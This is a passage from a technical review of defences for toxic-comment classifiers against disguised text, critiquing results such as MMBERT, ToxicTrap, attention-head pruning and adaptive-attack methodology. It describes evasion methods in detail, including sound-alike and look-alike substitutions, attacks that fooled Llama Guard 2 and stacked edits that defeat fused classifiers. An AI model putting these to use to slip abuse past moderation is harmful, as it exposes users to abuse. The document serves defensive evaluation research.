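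The router evidently shifts its weights with the type of disguise, and in the direction its designers intended, but this does not prove that the shifts improve accuracy. Xue and colleagues could have tested this by fixing the three weights at their averages and measuring whether accuracy fell. They also published only one accuracy figure for the whole benchmark, so it is unclear whether MMBERT does better on sound-alikes or on emoji, or whether the image expert's large weight on emoji helps.

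### Errors in the published scores

Some of the published F1 scores are mathematically impossible. For a single class, F1 can never exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall. The same limit holds after averaging over both classes:

$$\text{macro } F_1 \le \frac{\text{macro precision} + \text{macro recall}}{2}$$

On ToxiCloakCN, BERT has a precision of 80.5% and a recall of 80.7%, so its F1 score can be at most 80.6%, but the published score is 86.6%. For BERT-wwm, a variant of BERT, the limit is about 80.4% and the published score is 87.9%. These errors change the ranking. BERT-wwm appears to beat ChineseBERT on F1, although its accuracy is 6.3 points lower. The conference version repeats these scores.

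Accuracy is a safer guide, though MMBERT's own figures do not fit together perfectly either. Macro recall is the average of the recall on offensive and inoffensive posts, so on a balanced test set it should nearly equal accuracy. MMBERT's macro recall is 95.7% and its accuracy is 94.3%. These could both be right only if at least about two-thirds of the test posts belonged to one class. Alternatively, the recall figure may cover only offensive posts, contrary to the paper's description.

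Xue and colleagues also write that they kept the versions of the baseline models that performed best "on the test set". Choosing a model this way inflates its score, because the choice exploits chance features of the test data. They do not explain how they chose the final version of MMBERT. If they used the test set to choose only the baselines, MMBERT's true lead would be larger than the published lead.

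A result from another paper raises a bigger doubt about the scores on ordinary text. In *ToxiTrace*, Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Chinese RoBERTa model on ToxiCN three times and averaged 82.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Xue and colleagues report 88.8%. This gap is too large to be normal variation between training runs, and the two groups' RoBERTa results on COLD are almost identical, at 82.7% and 82.6%. The groups divided the data differently, which may explain part of the gap. Overlap between the training and test data is another possible cause.

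### Copies of test posts in the training data

ToxiCloakCN contains two disguised versions of every post. If Xue and colleagues used both and split them at random into training and test data, about 80% of the test posts would have their other version in the training data, with the same label. A classifier could then do well by matching a test post to its other version.

They give the size of the dataset as 4,582, the number of original posts. The test set would then have about 458 posts, and a model with 94.3% accuracy would misclassify about 26 of them. But they describe reviewing 50 misclassified posts from each test set. If the dataset contained both versions of every post, it would have 9,164 entries, with about 916 in the test set. MMBERT would then misclassify about 52, enough for the review they describe. This is indirect evidence that the dataset contained both versions.

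Such copies would help every model, but they could help MMBERT most. Outside the offensive words, each version leaves about 70% of the text unchanged, so only about $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ is written the same way in both. But replacing characters with sound-alikes barely changes how the text sounds, so roughly 70% would match in a recording. The speech channel would make it easier to recognise the second version of a post, so some of MMBERT's 5.9-point gain could come from memory instead of robustness.

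The undisguised originals are another possible source of overlap, because these 4,582 posts make up 38% of ToxiCN. Xue and colleagues do not make clear whether they trained a separate model for each dataset or combined the datasets. If they combined them, the training data could have included disguised copies of ToxiCN's test posts. That would raise scores on ToxiCN but not on COLD, which is the pattern in the comparison with *ToxiTrace*. The first training stage could have a similar problem, because it pairs disguised posts with their originals, and Xue and colleagues do not mention excluding test posts.

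Keeping all versions of a post on the same side of the split would remove the problem. Until someone repeats the test that way, the 94.3% is best treated as an upper estimate.

### A fixed set of disguises

These tests used a static attack, and every fine-tuned model had trained on the same kinds of perturbation, as in the "same attack" condition of Kurita and colleagues' experiments.

Xue and colleagues ran no adaptive attack, so nobody knows how well MMBERT would hold up against an attacker who could query it. They also did not test other disguises they describe as common, such as altering the parts of a character or writing "txl", the Pinyin initials of 同性恋 ("homosexuality"). Initials would be hard for the speech channel because a text-to-speech program would presumably read out the letters.

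Many of MMBERT's remaining errors had little to do with spelling. In the review of misclassified posts, 38% of the errors came from missing cultural context and 32% from sarcasm or reclaimed slurs. In one ToxiCN post, for example, the writer jokes about being gay, but the words alone do not distinguish the joke from an insult. Adding speech and image encodings of the same words would not help with such posts.

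### What the extra channels cost to run

MMBERT has 297.4 million parameters, about 2.7 times as many as standard BERT. The main network has 162.4 million, Whisper 49 million and CLIP 86 million. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, MMBERT takes 6.3 milliseconds to classify a 128-token text, compared with 3.5 for BERT. With less precise arithmetic, the times fall to 3.2 and 2.0 milliseconds. The router accounts for less than 3% of the computation.

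The parameter count does not include the text-to-speech program, and the timing probably doesn't either. A comment of 40 characters takes roughly 8 to 10 seconds to read aloud. Even a program that generates speech 100 times faster would need 80 to 100 milliseconds, more than ten times as long as the classification. For a platform that checks millions of comments, generating the speech could be the main expense.

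The published operation count for images also looks too low. Xue and colleagues report 2.56 billion operations for CLIP, out of 58.4 billion in total. CLIP cuts a picture into patches and runs nearly all of its 86 million parameters on each patch, so 2.56 billion operations would cover about 30 patches. A single picture of the standard size has 196 patches, and MMBERT needs one picture per token. This matters less in practice because a character always looks the same in a given font, so an operator could process each character's picture once and store the result. Speech is harder to store this way because the pronunciation of some characters depends on the words around them.

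## Alternatives that keep a single representation

In TextShield and RoCBert, correcting the text or training on disguised text contributed at least as much robustness as the extra channels did. An operator could therefore keep an ordinary text classifier and defend it in other ways, avoiding the cost of running more channels. Few researchers have tested such a defence and a multi-channel classifier on the same data with the same attack, so most published scores for these defences cannot be ranked against those of TextShield or MMBERT.

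### Cleaning rules and spelling-aware embeddings

Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and two other researchers, three of the four at Meta, listed ten ways in which people disguise text in Facebook posts. Bhalerao and colleagues handle five of them with two rules, a fuller version of the rule-based recovery that Eger and colleagues tried:

- The first rule looks for a space or symbol between every letter, as in "l i k e" or "l.i.k.e", and deletes it.
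- The second replaces look-alikes with standard letters, using Unicode's public list of confusable characters. It also covers 38 combinations of symbols that together resemble one character, such as "()" for "o".

The other five disguises, which follow no fixed pattern, are typos from neighbouring keys, swapped letters, repeated or missing vowels, stray spaces and stray punctuation. For these, Bhalerao and colleagues designed Continuous Word2Vec, a variant of Word2Vec that gives similarly spelled words similar embeddings. TextShield's skip-gram training also comes from Word2Vec, which dates from 2013.

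Ordinary Word2Vec treats each word as a separate dictionary entry, with no link between "idiot" and "idi0t". The continuous version describes a word by its similarity to about 385 reference words, which a program picks to cover the range of spellings in the training posts. If $L(a,b)$ is the number of single-character edits that turn word $a$ into word $b$, their similarity is:

$$s(a,b) = \begin{cases} 2\min(|a|,|b|) & \text{if } a = b \\[4pt] \dfrac{\min(|a|,|b|)}{L(a,b)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

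Suppose the only reference words are "idiot" and "table". "Idiot" gets the vector (10, 1), because it matches the first word exactly and is five edits from the second. "Idi0t" gets (5, 1), which points in almost the same direction, while "table" gets (1, 10). A learned matrix turns each vector into an embedding, and training adjusts the matrix so that a word's embedding helps predict the words around it.

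For 100 dictionary words, the distance between two words' embeddings had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of edits between the words. The correlation was 0.05 for FastText, which builds embeddings from fragments of spelling. This confirms that the design works as intended. The drawback of a high correlation is that words with similar spellings but different meanings may get the same description, as Bhalerao and colleagues expect for "probable" and "provable".

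Stray spaces and punctuation also remain a problem, because they split a word in two before the embedding step. When random spaces were added to dictionary words, the average embedding of the pieces was as far from the original word's embedding as a random word's would be. FastText reduced that distance by about 60%. The "st.upid" that got past Perspective in 2017 is an example, and the first rule would miss it because the dot appears only once.

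Bhalerao and colleagues tested the defences on engagement bait, posts that ask people to like, share or comment. Their program used the ten disguises to perturb every word of more than two letters. The table gives the AUC of each classifier. The FastText results are for training on 10,000 posts, half of which were perturbed in the adversarially trained version.

| Classifier | Ordinary posts | Perturbed posts |
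|---|---|---|
| Continuous Word2Vec with rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText with rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| FastText with adversarial training | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| FastText with both | 0.787 | 0.750 |

Continuous Word2Vec's performance dropped the least under attack, but FastText with the same text-cleaning rules performed better on both ordinary and perturbed posts. On perturbed posts, the rules raised FastText's AUC by 0.116, while adversarial training raised it by only 0.014. The rules did not lower its AUC on ordinary posts. Cleaning the text was therefore the most useful part of the pipeline, at least against a static attack that used the disguises the rules were written to handle. The experiment did not include toxic comments or a multi-channel classifier.

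A fixed list of replacements is not enough to correct sound-alikes, because a Chinese character can stand for many others. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of toxic words and a graph of characters that sound alike to find every stretch of text that could be a disguised toxic word. A language model then uses the context to identify which of these really are. The method needs no training, unlike TextShield's translation-based corrector, but it cannot recover a word that is missing from the list of toxic words.

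### Adversarial training against a repeated attack

Adversarial training helped FastText only a little, but it can help much more when the training examples come from an attack on the classifier itself. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* with ToxicTrap, an attack designed to make toxic text pass as harmless.

Like TextBugger, ToxicTrap queries the classifier to find the most important words and alters those first. For each one, it tries inserting, deleting and swapping letters, substituting look-alikes, and replacing the word with one of 20 words of similar meaning. It stops when the classifier labels the text non-toxic or the number of changes reaches a limit.

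Bespalov and colleagues added successful attacks to the training data, then ran ToxicTrap again on the retrained classifiers, so the attacker could adapt to the defence. Their data were tweets, each labelled harmless, offensive or hateful, and comments from Jigsaw.

| Data and training | Attack success before | Attack success after | F1 on ordinary text before | F1 on ordinary text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
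| Tweets, trained on ToxicTrap | 72% | 11% | 0.730 | 0.738 |
| Tweets, trained on five other attacks | 72% | 6% | 0.730 | 0.685 |
| Comments, toxic or harmless | 99% | 60% | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Comments, labelled by type of toxicity | 99% | 72% | 0.587 | 0.594 |

Training on ToxicTrap did not reduce performance on ordinary text. It protected the tweet classifier well, but most attacks on the comment classifiers still succeeded. The share of toxic text in each dataset may explain part of the difference. About 80% of the tweets are toxic, compared with 5% of the comments, so a tweet classifier can learn to treat unfamiliar words as toxic without making many mistakes. The attack success rate would not show this, because ToxicTrap does not include attacks designed to get harmless text flagged.

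Bespalov and colleagues call ToxicTrap an unseen attack for the classifier trained on five other attacks. However, one of those five was a version of TextBugger that makes the same kinds of character edits as ToxicTrap and also substitutes similar words. The result is therefore better evidence of robustness to a new search method than to new kinds of edits.

Some of the original successes were also not really evasions. For example, ToxicTrap got a tweet complaining about a band's tour classified as harmless by changing a swear word to "lousy", and few moderators would disagree with that classification. Disguises that preserve the original insult, like those in the TextShield tests, avoid this problem. TextShield's attack success rates of 22% to 29% fall between the results for tweets and comments here, but the language, data and attack were all different.

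### Switching off attention heads

An operator doesn't need to retrain a classifier if an attack works through a small part of the network that they can switch off. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for such parts among BERT's attention heads. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head mixes information between words differently.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga's attack uses full access to the classifier's internal calculations to replace whole words. For example, BERT recognised a sentence comparing someone's "observations" to those of imbeciles as toxic, but classified it as non-toxic when the attack changed "observations" to "terms". The researchers collected texts that had fooled the classifier, set the output of each attention head to zero in turn, and measured how many errors each change corrected. They then permanently switched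 off the two most harmful heads.

They compared this with two kinds of adversarial training. Augmentation adds attacked texts to the training data, while the fast gradient method perturbs the embeddings during training without changing the words. The table gives BERT's accuracy on Jigsaw comments and on ToxiGen, a set of GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups.

| Defence | Jigsaw, ordinary | Jigsaw, attacked | ToxiGen, ordinary | ToxiGen, attacked |
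|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.88% | 0.00% | 82.33% | 0.20% |
| Two heads switched off | 94.71% | 66.00% | 81.36% | 29.10% |
| Fast gradient method | 94.96% | 42.74% | 83.16% | 34.96% |
| Augmentation | 88.74% | 65.81% | 82.87% | 45.31% |

Accuracy without a defence is close to zero because the attacked texts had already fooled the classifier. On Jigsaw, switching off two heads seems to match augmentation while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.17 points, compared with 6.14 for augmentation. On ToxiGen, augmentation worked better and did not lower clean accuracy.

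The Jigsaw result is much weaker than it looks. Only 7.9% of the ordinary test comments are toxic, and the attacked set is similarly imbalanced because the attack also made harmless comments look toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 92.1% accurate on the ordinary comments and roughly 90% accurate on the attacked ones, far above every defence in the table.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also measured the effect of switching off the heads as they varied the share of toxic comments. With 10% toxic comments, accuracy on attacked text rose by 66.5 points. With 90%, it rose by only 7.3. If $r$ is the toxic share, and $B_t$ and $B_h$ are the gains on toxic and harmless comments, the overall gain is:

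$$B(r) = rB_t + (1-r)B_h$$

Solving this for the two measured gains gives $B_h \approx 74$ points and $B_t \approx 0$. The same calculation can be done for ordinary text.

| Estimated change in BERT's accuracy on Jigsaw | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | −21 points | +1 point |
| Attacked text | 0 points | +74 points |

The estimates also predict the gains measured at a toxic share of 50% to within half a point. Switching off the two heads therefore made BERT flag fewer comments without helping it catch attacked toxic ones. This corrected false alarms but let through about a fifth more of the ordinary toxic comments. For RoBERTa, the loss on ordinary toxic comments was about 41 points.

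On ToxiGen, the same calculation gives gains of about 13 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa on attacked toxic statements, so the method can sometimes restore detection of abuse. Augmentation still did better overall on ToxiGen, but its 65.81% on Jigsaw comes from the same imbalanced set and is a poor measure of how much abuse it caught.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also did not run the attack again after switching off the heads, so an attacker might find substitutions that work through other heads. Their test of Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, shows how much more successful an attack can be when it is tuned against its target. Texts tuned against BERT and RoBERTa fooled Llama Guard 2 2% to 15% of the time, while a direct attack on ToxiGen statements succeeded 80% of the time. The attack also replaces words instead of misspelling them, so extra glyph or phonetic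 channels would give little protection against it.

### Learning new disguises as they appear

Kang and colleagues found that training BERT classifiers on one kind of perturbation gave little protection against other kinds. They therefore built *ContiGuard*, which learns nine kinds one after another, as a moderation team would encounter them. A classifier updated this way tends to get worse at handling the kinds it learned earlier, so ContiGuard keeps a few representative examples of each and trains on them again with every update.

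It also uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to explain each text. The prompt asks how to look for a hidden meaning, why that approach makes sense, and what the text probably means. BERT turns the original text into a list of numbers $x$ and the explanation into a list $a$, and ContiGuard combines them:

$$f = \frac{x + wa}{1 + w}$$

A small network sets the weight $w$ based on the differences between $x$ and $a$. This is a form of fusion, but the second input is an interpretation of the text rather than its shape or sound. Another training step strengthens the features that separate toxic from harmless text and suppresses the rest.

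Kang and colleagues report the following average accuracy on the nine kinds of perturbation after the last update:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, trained on each kind in turn | 78.3% |
| BERT, trained on all nine together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without explanations | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without remembered examples | 84.7% |

ContiGuard scored about 22 points higher than Perspective, but BERT trained on all nine kinds of perturbation together did almost as well as ContiGuard and needed no large language model. ContiGuard's main advantage is that it does not have to store and reuse all the old training data. Without the language model's explanations, it did worse than BERT trained on all nine kinds.

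ContiGuard also had an advantage in the comparison with Perspective because it trained on output from the program that generated the test perturbations. Kang and colleagues chose which words to alter partly by using Perspective's scores, and they kept only texts that had evaded existing detectors. But the harmless comments had the same perturbations as the toxic ones, so ContiGuard could not succeed by flagging odd spelling.

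The classifier's accuracy was 3% lower on perturbed text than on ordinary text, which implies about 89% on ordinary text. Measuring how much training on perturbed text reduced accuracy would require comparing it with the same classifier trained without such text.

ContiGuard reached 80.6% on abbreviations such as "BTM", compared with Perspective's 50.9%. None of the four channels preserves the phrase behind an abbreviation, but a classifier can learn common abbreviations from examples or from a language model's explanation. ContiGuard has not been compared with a multi-channel classifier on this dataset, so its advantage over one on abbreviations is only inferred from how the channels work.

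Kang and colleagues then tested it on NoisyHate, a collection of disguises written by people. It scored higher there than on the artificial perturbations, and well above the 67.2% of the best detector in the original NoisyHate paper. Training on only 20% to 60% of the artificial data improved the result further, perhaps because real disguises are milder than generated ones. A version that skips the language model after training also did well on NoisyHate and processed about 220 texts a second.

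### Examples for a language model

A language model can also classify the text directly. The nine models that Yang and colleagues tested on toxic Chinese text performed much worse once the sentences were disguised. A program altered 28% of the characters on average, and four readers helped remove sentences that had become too hard to understand. The table gives the detection rates for four of the models when they were given instructions in Chinese.

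| Model | Undisguised | Sound-alikes | Pinyin initials | Split characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8% | 48.6% | 57.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 49.0% | 55.7% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 39.0% | 41.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 83.0% |

The wording of the instructions mattered as well. With English instructions, GPT-4o's average detection rate over all eight disguises fell from 72.6% to 44.3%.

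Yang and colleagues tried to improve the models by including ten examples of each disguise in the prompt and, separately, by fine-tuning them on a small number of examples. They compared the two methods on GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
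| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 examples | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 32.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

Fine-tuning on more examples did not reduce the false alarms. A fine-tuned model flagged harmless sentences, including a compliment to someone who runs five kilometres a day. Putting examples in the prompt achieved most of the improvement with few extra false alarms.

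If 50 of 1,000 posts were toxic and all 50 used split characters, the model fine-tuned on ten examples would catch about 49 of them and flag 291 harmless posts. With examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the model would catch about 44 and flag 38 harmless posts. Fine-tuning would catch about five more toxic posts but also flag about 250 more harmless ones.

Even the 4.0% false-alarm rate may underestimate the rate in real use, because Yang and colleagues measured it on undisguised harmless sentences. A model that had learned to flag all disguised text would still do well on that measure. This may well have happened here, since people who checked the explanations found that the model with examples in its prompt had misread 73% of the split characters and 60% of the initials.

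The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer models in SinoGlyphBench, such as GPT-5.5, were still vulnerable to altered shapes, but that test did not cover sound-alikes.

### Training text-only models on sound-alikes

Wu and colleagues used far more sound-alike training examples than Yang and colleagues did. They created HED-COLD by disguising 10,000 sentences from COLD, the set of ordinary Chinese comments that MMBERT was also tested on.

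To imitate real typing, they took their substitutions from Google's Chinese input software, which suggests characters as people type. For example, 废物 ("loser") can become 飞舞 ("flutter"), since both are pronounced "fei wu". They also included suggestions from Wubi, a way of typing characters by their structure, so some substitutions are based on shape. A program rearranged some of the sentences and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much. People who checked a sample of the rest found that 96% had kept their meaning and tone.

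One alternative is to pair each original sentence with its disguised version and train the model to give both the same label. RoCBert also pairs sentences with their disguised versions, but this method does so during fine-tuning and uses only text. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training on COLD and after training with the disguised sentences added.

| Model | COLD, ordinary training | COLD, disguises added | HED-COLD, ordinary training | HED-COLD, disguises added |
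|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.5% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% | 82.1% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.3% | 85.8% |

The added sentences did not reduce any model's accuracy on ordinary text, but they improved BERT's and RoBERTa's accuracy on disguised text by only about 2 points. These two models had little lost accuracy to recover, since with ordinary training they scored only about 1 point lower on HED-COLD than on COLD.

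The large gains for the Qwen models probably have little to do with sound-alikes. With ordinary training, the smaller model flagged almost everything. It caught 96% of offensive comments in COLD, but fewer than half of the comments it flagged were offensive. The new training raised its accuracy on undisguised comments by 26 points, so it must have fixed a more basic problem.

On ordinary comments from COLD, Wu and colleagues' text-only RoBERTa reached 83.8%, close to the 84.2% of MMBERT, a fusion model. The comparison is rough because the data may have been split differently, but the set-ups seem similar, since RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 82.4% in their experiment and 82.6% in the MMBERT paper.

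No equally good comparison exists for disguised text. Wu and colleagues also report state-of-the-art results on ToxiCloakCN, the dataset on which MMBERT scored 94.3%. But MMBERT's training data may have contained other versions of the posts it was tested on, so a fair ranking would require training and testing both systems on the same split.

### Adding Pinyin to the same model

A more direct way to measure the value of a second representation is to give the same model the same posts with and without it. *Lost in Pronunciation* does this with 500 real posts from the Chinese social network RedNote. Half are offensive, but all contain words disguised by sound. In one offensive post, the characters mean "this building is sheltered from the wind" but sound like "this idiot has gone crazy" when read aloud.

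Adding a post's Pinyin, without tone marks, to GPT-4o's input raised the share of offensive posts it detected from 43.6% to 50.0%. This was 16 more posts, with three more false alarms. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share rose from 52.4% to 58.0%, with two more false alarms. Adding Pinyin thus helped both models on real posts, whereas on the artificial ToxiCloakCN benchmark it had lowered scores as often as it raised them.

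The text-only reasoning model o3-mini did about as well as the models with Pinyin. It caught 54.4% of the offensive posts and had the best F1 score in the test, at 0.672, just ahead of Qwen2.5-32B with Pinyin at 0.668. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it worse, and it caught only 37.2%. In its reasoning about the building post, GPT-4o treated the sentence as an ordinary description and found no sign of a sound-alike.

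## Attackers who adapt to the fused classifier

People who post comments type one string of characters, and the classifier computes every channel from it. If $s$ is the string, and $c_w$, $c_g$ and $c_p$ are the steps that turn it into word, glyph and phonetic embeddings, the classifier's score is:

$$z = f(c_w(s),\ c_g(s),\ c_p(s))$$

Any edit to $s$ can therefore change all three inputs, and the attacker can add a second edit to damage a channel that the first left intact. Li and colleagues allowed some stacking of edits in their attack on TextShield. One of their disguises replaces both characters of the Chinese word for "gambling" with look-alikes and inserts a Latin letter between them.

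The shared string also limits the attacker. Replacing a word with an exact sound-alike may disrupt the word channel, but it leaves the phonetic channel intact. Each further edit makes the comment harder to read, and the attacker needs the insult to stay readable.

### Why shared damage matters

The linear model from Kim and Ghosh gives a sense of how much a second channel helps. As before, the weight $\beta_3$ of the shared information is the sum of $g_1$ for one source and $g_2$ for the other. Kim and Ghosh assume that the noise in one source is independent of the noise in the other, which is reasonable for a camera and a laser scanner. For text channels, it makes more sense to allow a correlation $\rho$ between the two. If the noise in each channel has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error has standard deviation:

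$$\sigma\sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + 2\rho g_1 g_2}$$

With equal weights, this becomes $\beta_3\sigma\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. Two independent channels ($\rho = 0$) have 71% of the error of a single channel. At $\rho = 0.8$ they have 95%, and at $\rho = 1$ the second channel doesn't reduce the error.

The correlation between the word and phonetic channels depends on how people disguise their words. It would be low if most writers used sound-alikes and high if most used abbreviations. An attacker who knows about both channels will look for edits that damage both, so the average over ordinary disguises underestimates the correlation under such an attack.

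### When an attacker can reach only one source

Kim and Ghosh also tested a real detector, which finds cars using a camera and a laser scanner. They added random noise to one source at a time and recorded the lower of the two average precision scores. (Average precision is higher when the detector finds more of the cars with fewer false detections.) On the easiest cars, the score fell from 76.4% on clean data to 47.4% with one noisy source.

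They then trained the detector on clean and noisy examples in turn. For the noisy examples, they minimised the loss from whichever source did the most harm:

$$L = \max_i\ \ell\big(y,\ f(x_1, \ldots, x_i + \varepsilon_i, \ldots, x_n)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $y$ is the right answer and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in source $i$. Training on one noisy source at a time raised the score with one noisy source to 71.7% and left the clean score at 76.3%. Training with noise in both sources at once raised the score with one noisy source only to 61.5%. On moderately difficult cars, training on one noisy source at a time also helped, but the clean score fell from 72.7% to 67.1%.

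A deliberate attack does far more damage than random noise. Yang and colleagues attacked fusion models for video, sound and text. Their attacker had full knowledge of the model but could alter only one source. The table gives accuracy in naming only the verb of the action in kitchen videos and in judging whether a filmed review is positive or negative. The last column gives results for a model they trained without the attacked source.

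| Task and attacked source | Ordinary fusion, clean | Ordinary fusion, attacked | Robust fusion, attacked | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs, picture | 59.0% | 0.1% | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| Verbs, sound | 59.0% | 0.1% | 46.5% | 53.9% |
| Reviews, picture | 79.8% | 51.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Reviews, text | 79.8% | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Replacing one word per sentence pushed ordinary fusion below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the picture and sound were intact. Robust fusion recovered most of the loss but did slightly worse in every row than a model that never received the attacked source.

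Their method adds a small network that compares the sources. For $k$ sources, it gives a probability $o_i$ that source $i$ is the odd one out, and a probability $o_{k+1}$ that all of them agree. The model then mixes $k+1$ ways of combining the sources:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i\, e_i + o_{k+1}\, e_{k+1}$$

Each $e_i$ combines every source except source $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. On the reviews, the network identified altered text 86.4% of the time and classified 94.8% of unaltered reviews as consistent. On the kitchen videos, where the sources overlap less, it classified only 66.8% of unaltered clips as consistent. Robust fusion did not lower clean accuracy on either task, but it lowered average precision by 1.6 to 3.0 points in a third test, on object detection.

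With text channels, this method could exclude the wrong one. In the constructed example at the start, only the glyph channel still detects "l0ser", so a network trained to drop the channel that disagrees with the others could discard the only remaining evidence of the insult. Yang and colleagues leave simultaneous attacks on several sources to future work, but such attacks are normal for text channels.

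The training principle should still apply. A text classifier needs training examples in which its channels fail in the same combinations that real disguises produce. Corrupting one channel's embedding at a time would miss many of those combinations, so it is probably better to disguise the text itself and recompute every channel's embedding.

### A channel that the wording cannot change

Some information about a comment, such as the age of the account that posted it, does not come from its text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how much such information helps when an attacker rewrites the text. The task was to decide which of 2,432 Twitter accounts were bots. Katyal trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 12 features of an account's text, 24 features of the account itself (such as its age and number of followers),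 or both.

In the first attack, a program rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human ones, for example by removing excess links and hashtags. In the second, harsher attack, Katyal replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts. The table gives the AUC on the test accounts.

| Features | Original | Tweets rewritten | Text features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
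| Account only | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Rewriting the tweets did not change the combined classifier's AUC, mainly because the classifier barely used the text. It relied on account features, such as the creation date, which editing a tweet cannot change. Its 12 most important features all described the account, and adding the text raised the AUC by only 0.003. Once the text features became misleading, the combined classifier did slightly worse than the account features alone.

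A toxicity classifier cannot ignore the text in this way, because accounts can post both insults and friendly comments, whatever their age or follower count. Account history could still help a platform decide which doubtful comments to send to a moderator.

The bot data were also unusually easy to classify. They date from 2017 and 2018, and 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. The attacks did not use a language model, and bot operators can buy old accounts.

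### What a serious adaptive test involves

The standards for adaptive testing come mostly from research on image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to the pixels. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences. They used existing techniques but had to design a separate attack for each defence. Testing a new defence only against an attack that worked on an earlier one is therefore not enough to show that it is robust.

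Several of their recommendations apply directly to text:

- The attack should include the whole system, especially any step that processes the input first. For TextShield that means the correction program, and for MMBERT the text-to-speech program.
- The attacker should find the part that provides most of the protection and concentrate on it.
- The attacker should aim for something that really measures progress towards a wrong classification, and should try more than one search method.
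- Adversarial training should use a strong attack, since a model trained against a weak one may not resist anything stronger.

An attacker has trouble measuring progress against a classifier that combines several channels. Suppose the classifier uses the highest of its three channel scores. An edit that hides an insult from one channel leaves the result unchanged, and so does an edit that hides it from a second. An attacker who judges each edit by its immediate effect, as in TextBugger, has no reason to keep either, even though three such edits, one for each channel, would get the insult past the classifier.

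The TextShield results may partly reflect this effect. Li and colleagues found that nearly every edit lowered the fully defended BiLSTM's confidence that a comment was abusive by less than 0.2, while more than 40% of edits lowered the undefended BiLSTM's confidence by over 0.4. They interpret the smaller drops as robustness, which is probably partly right. But small drops also give a step-by-step search less guidance, and only a different kind of search could distinguish between the two explanations.

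An image defence with a similar design failed for this reason. It feeds copies of one image at several resolutions into a network, collects predictions from several layers and, for each class, uses the third-highest adjusted score. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), a standard automated attack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The researchers then attacked a copy that used a plain average instead of the third-highest score, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. After some further tuning, this attack reduced accuracy to 11%. The test used 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

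### Why several weak defences may not make a strong one

Classifiers fuse channels in the hope that an attacker who gets past one will fail against another. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their attacker knew everything about each defence, and they measured how much the attacker had to change an image as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

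Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and reports an attack if the results differ too much. This resembles checking whether text channels disagree. On handwritten digits, the attacker needed an average change of 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 4.76 against colour reduction and smoothing together. Adding smoothing raised the change needed by 23%, but the attack still succeeded on every image.

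He et al. also combined three attack detectors that other researchers had designed independently. The change to an image needed to evade detection rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still invisible. Images made to evade one detector often evaded another, at rates from 18% to 96% depending on the pair. A third defence, a group of classifiers that each specialised in certain digits, increased the necessary change by 81% but also failed on every image.

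These results may be too pessimistic for text. An attacker can nearly double an invisible change to a photograph without anyone noticing, but readers will notice if the number of altered words in a short comment doubles. A defense that forces attackers to make modestly larger changes could therefore stop more attacks on text than on images. In TextShield, correction and fusion together stopped more adaptive attacks than either alone. But TextShield's attacker could only send queries, while He and colleagues gave theirs full knowledge of the model.

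### Recent tests on text

Recent research on text defences often falls short of the standard for images. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, covers four defences based on diffusion, a method that learns to remove noise in small steps. Three protect text classifiers. According to the survey, nobody has tested any of the four with an attack optimised through the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same weakness in many academic tests of defences against instructions hidden in a language model's input.

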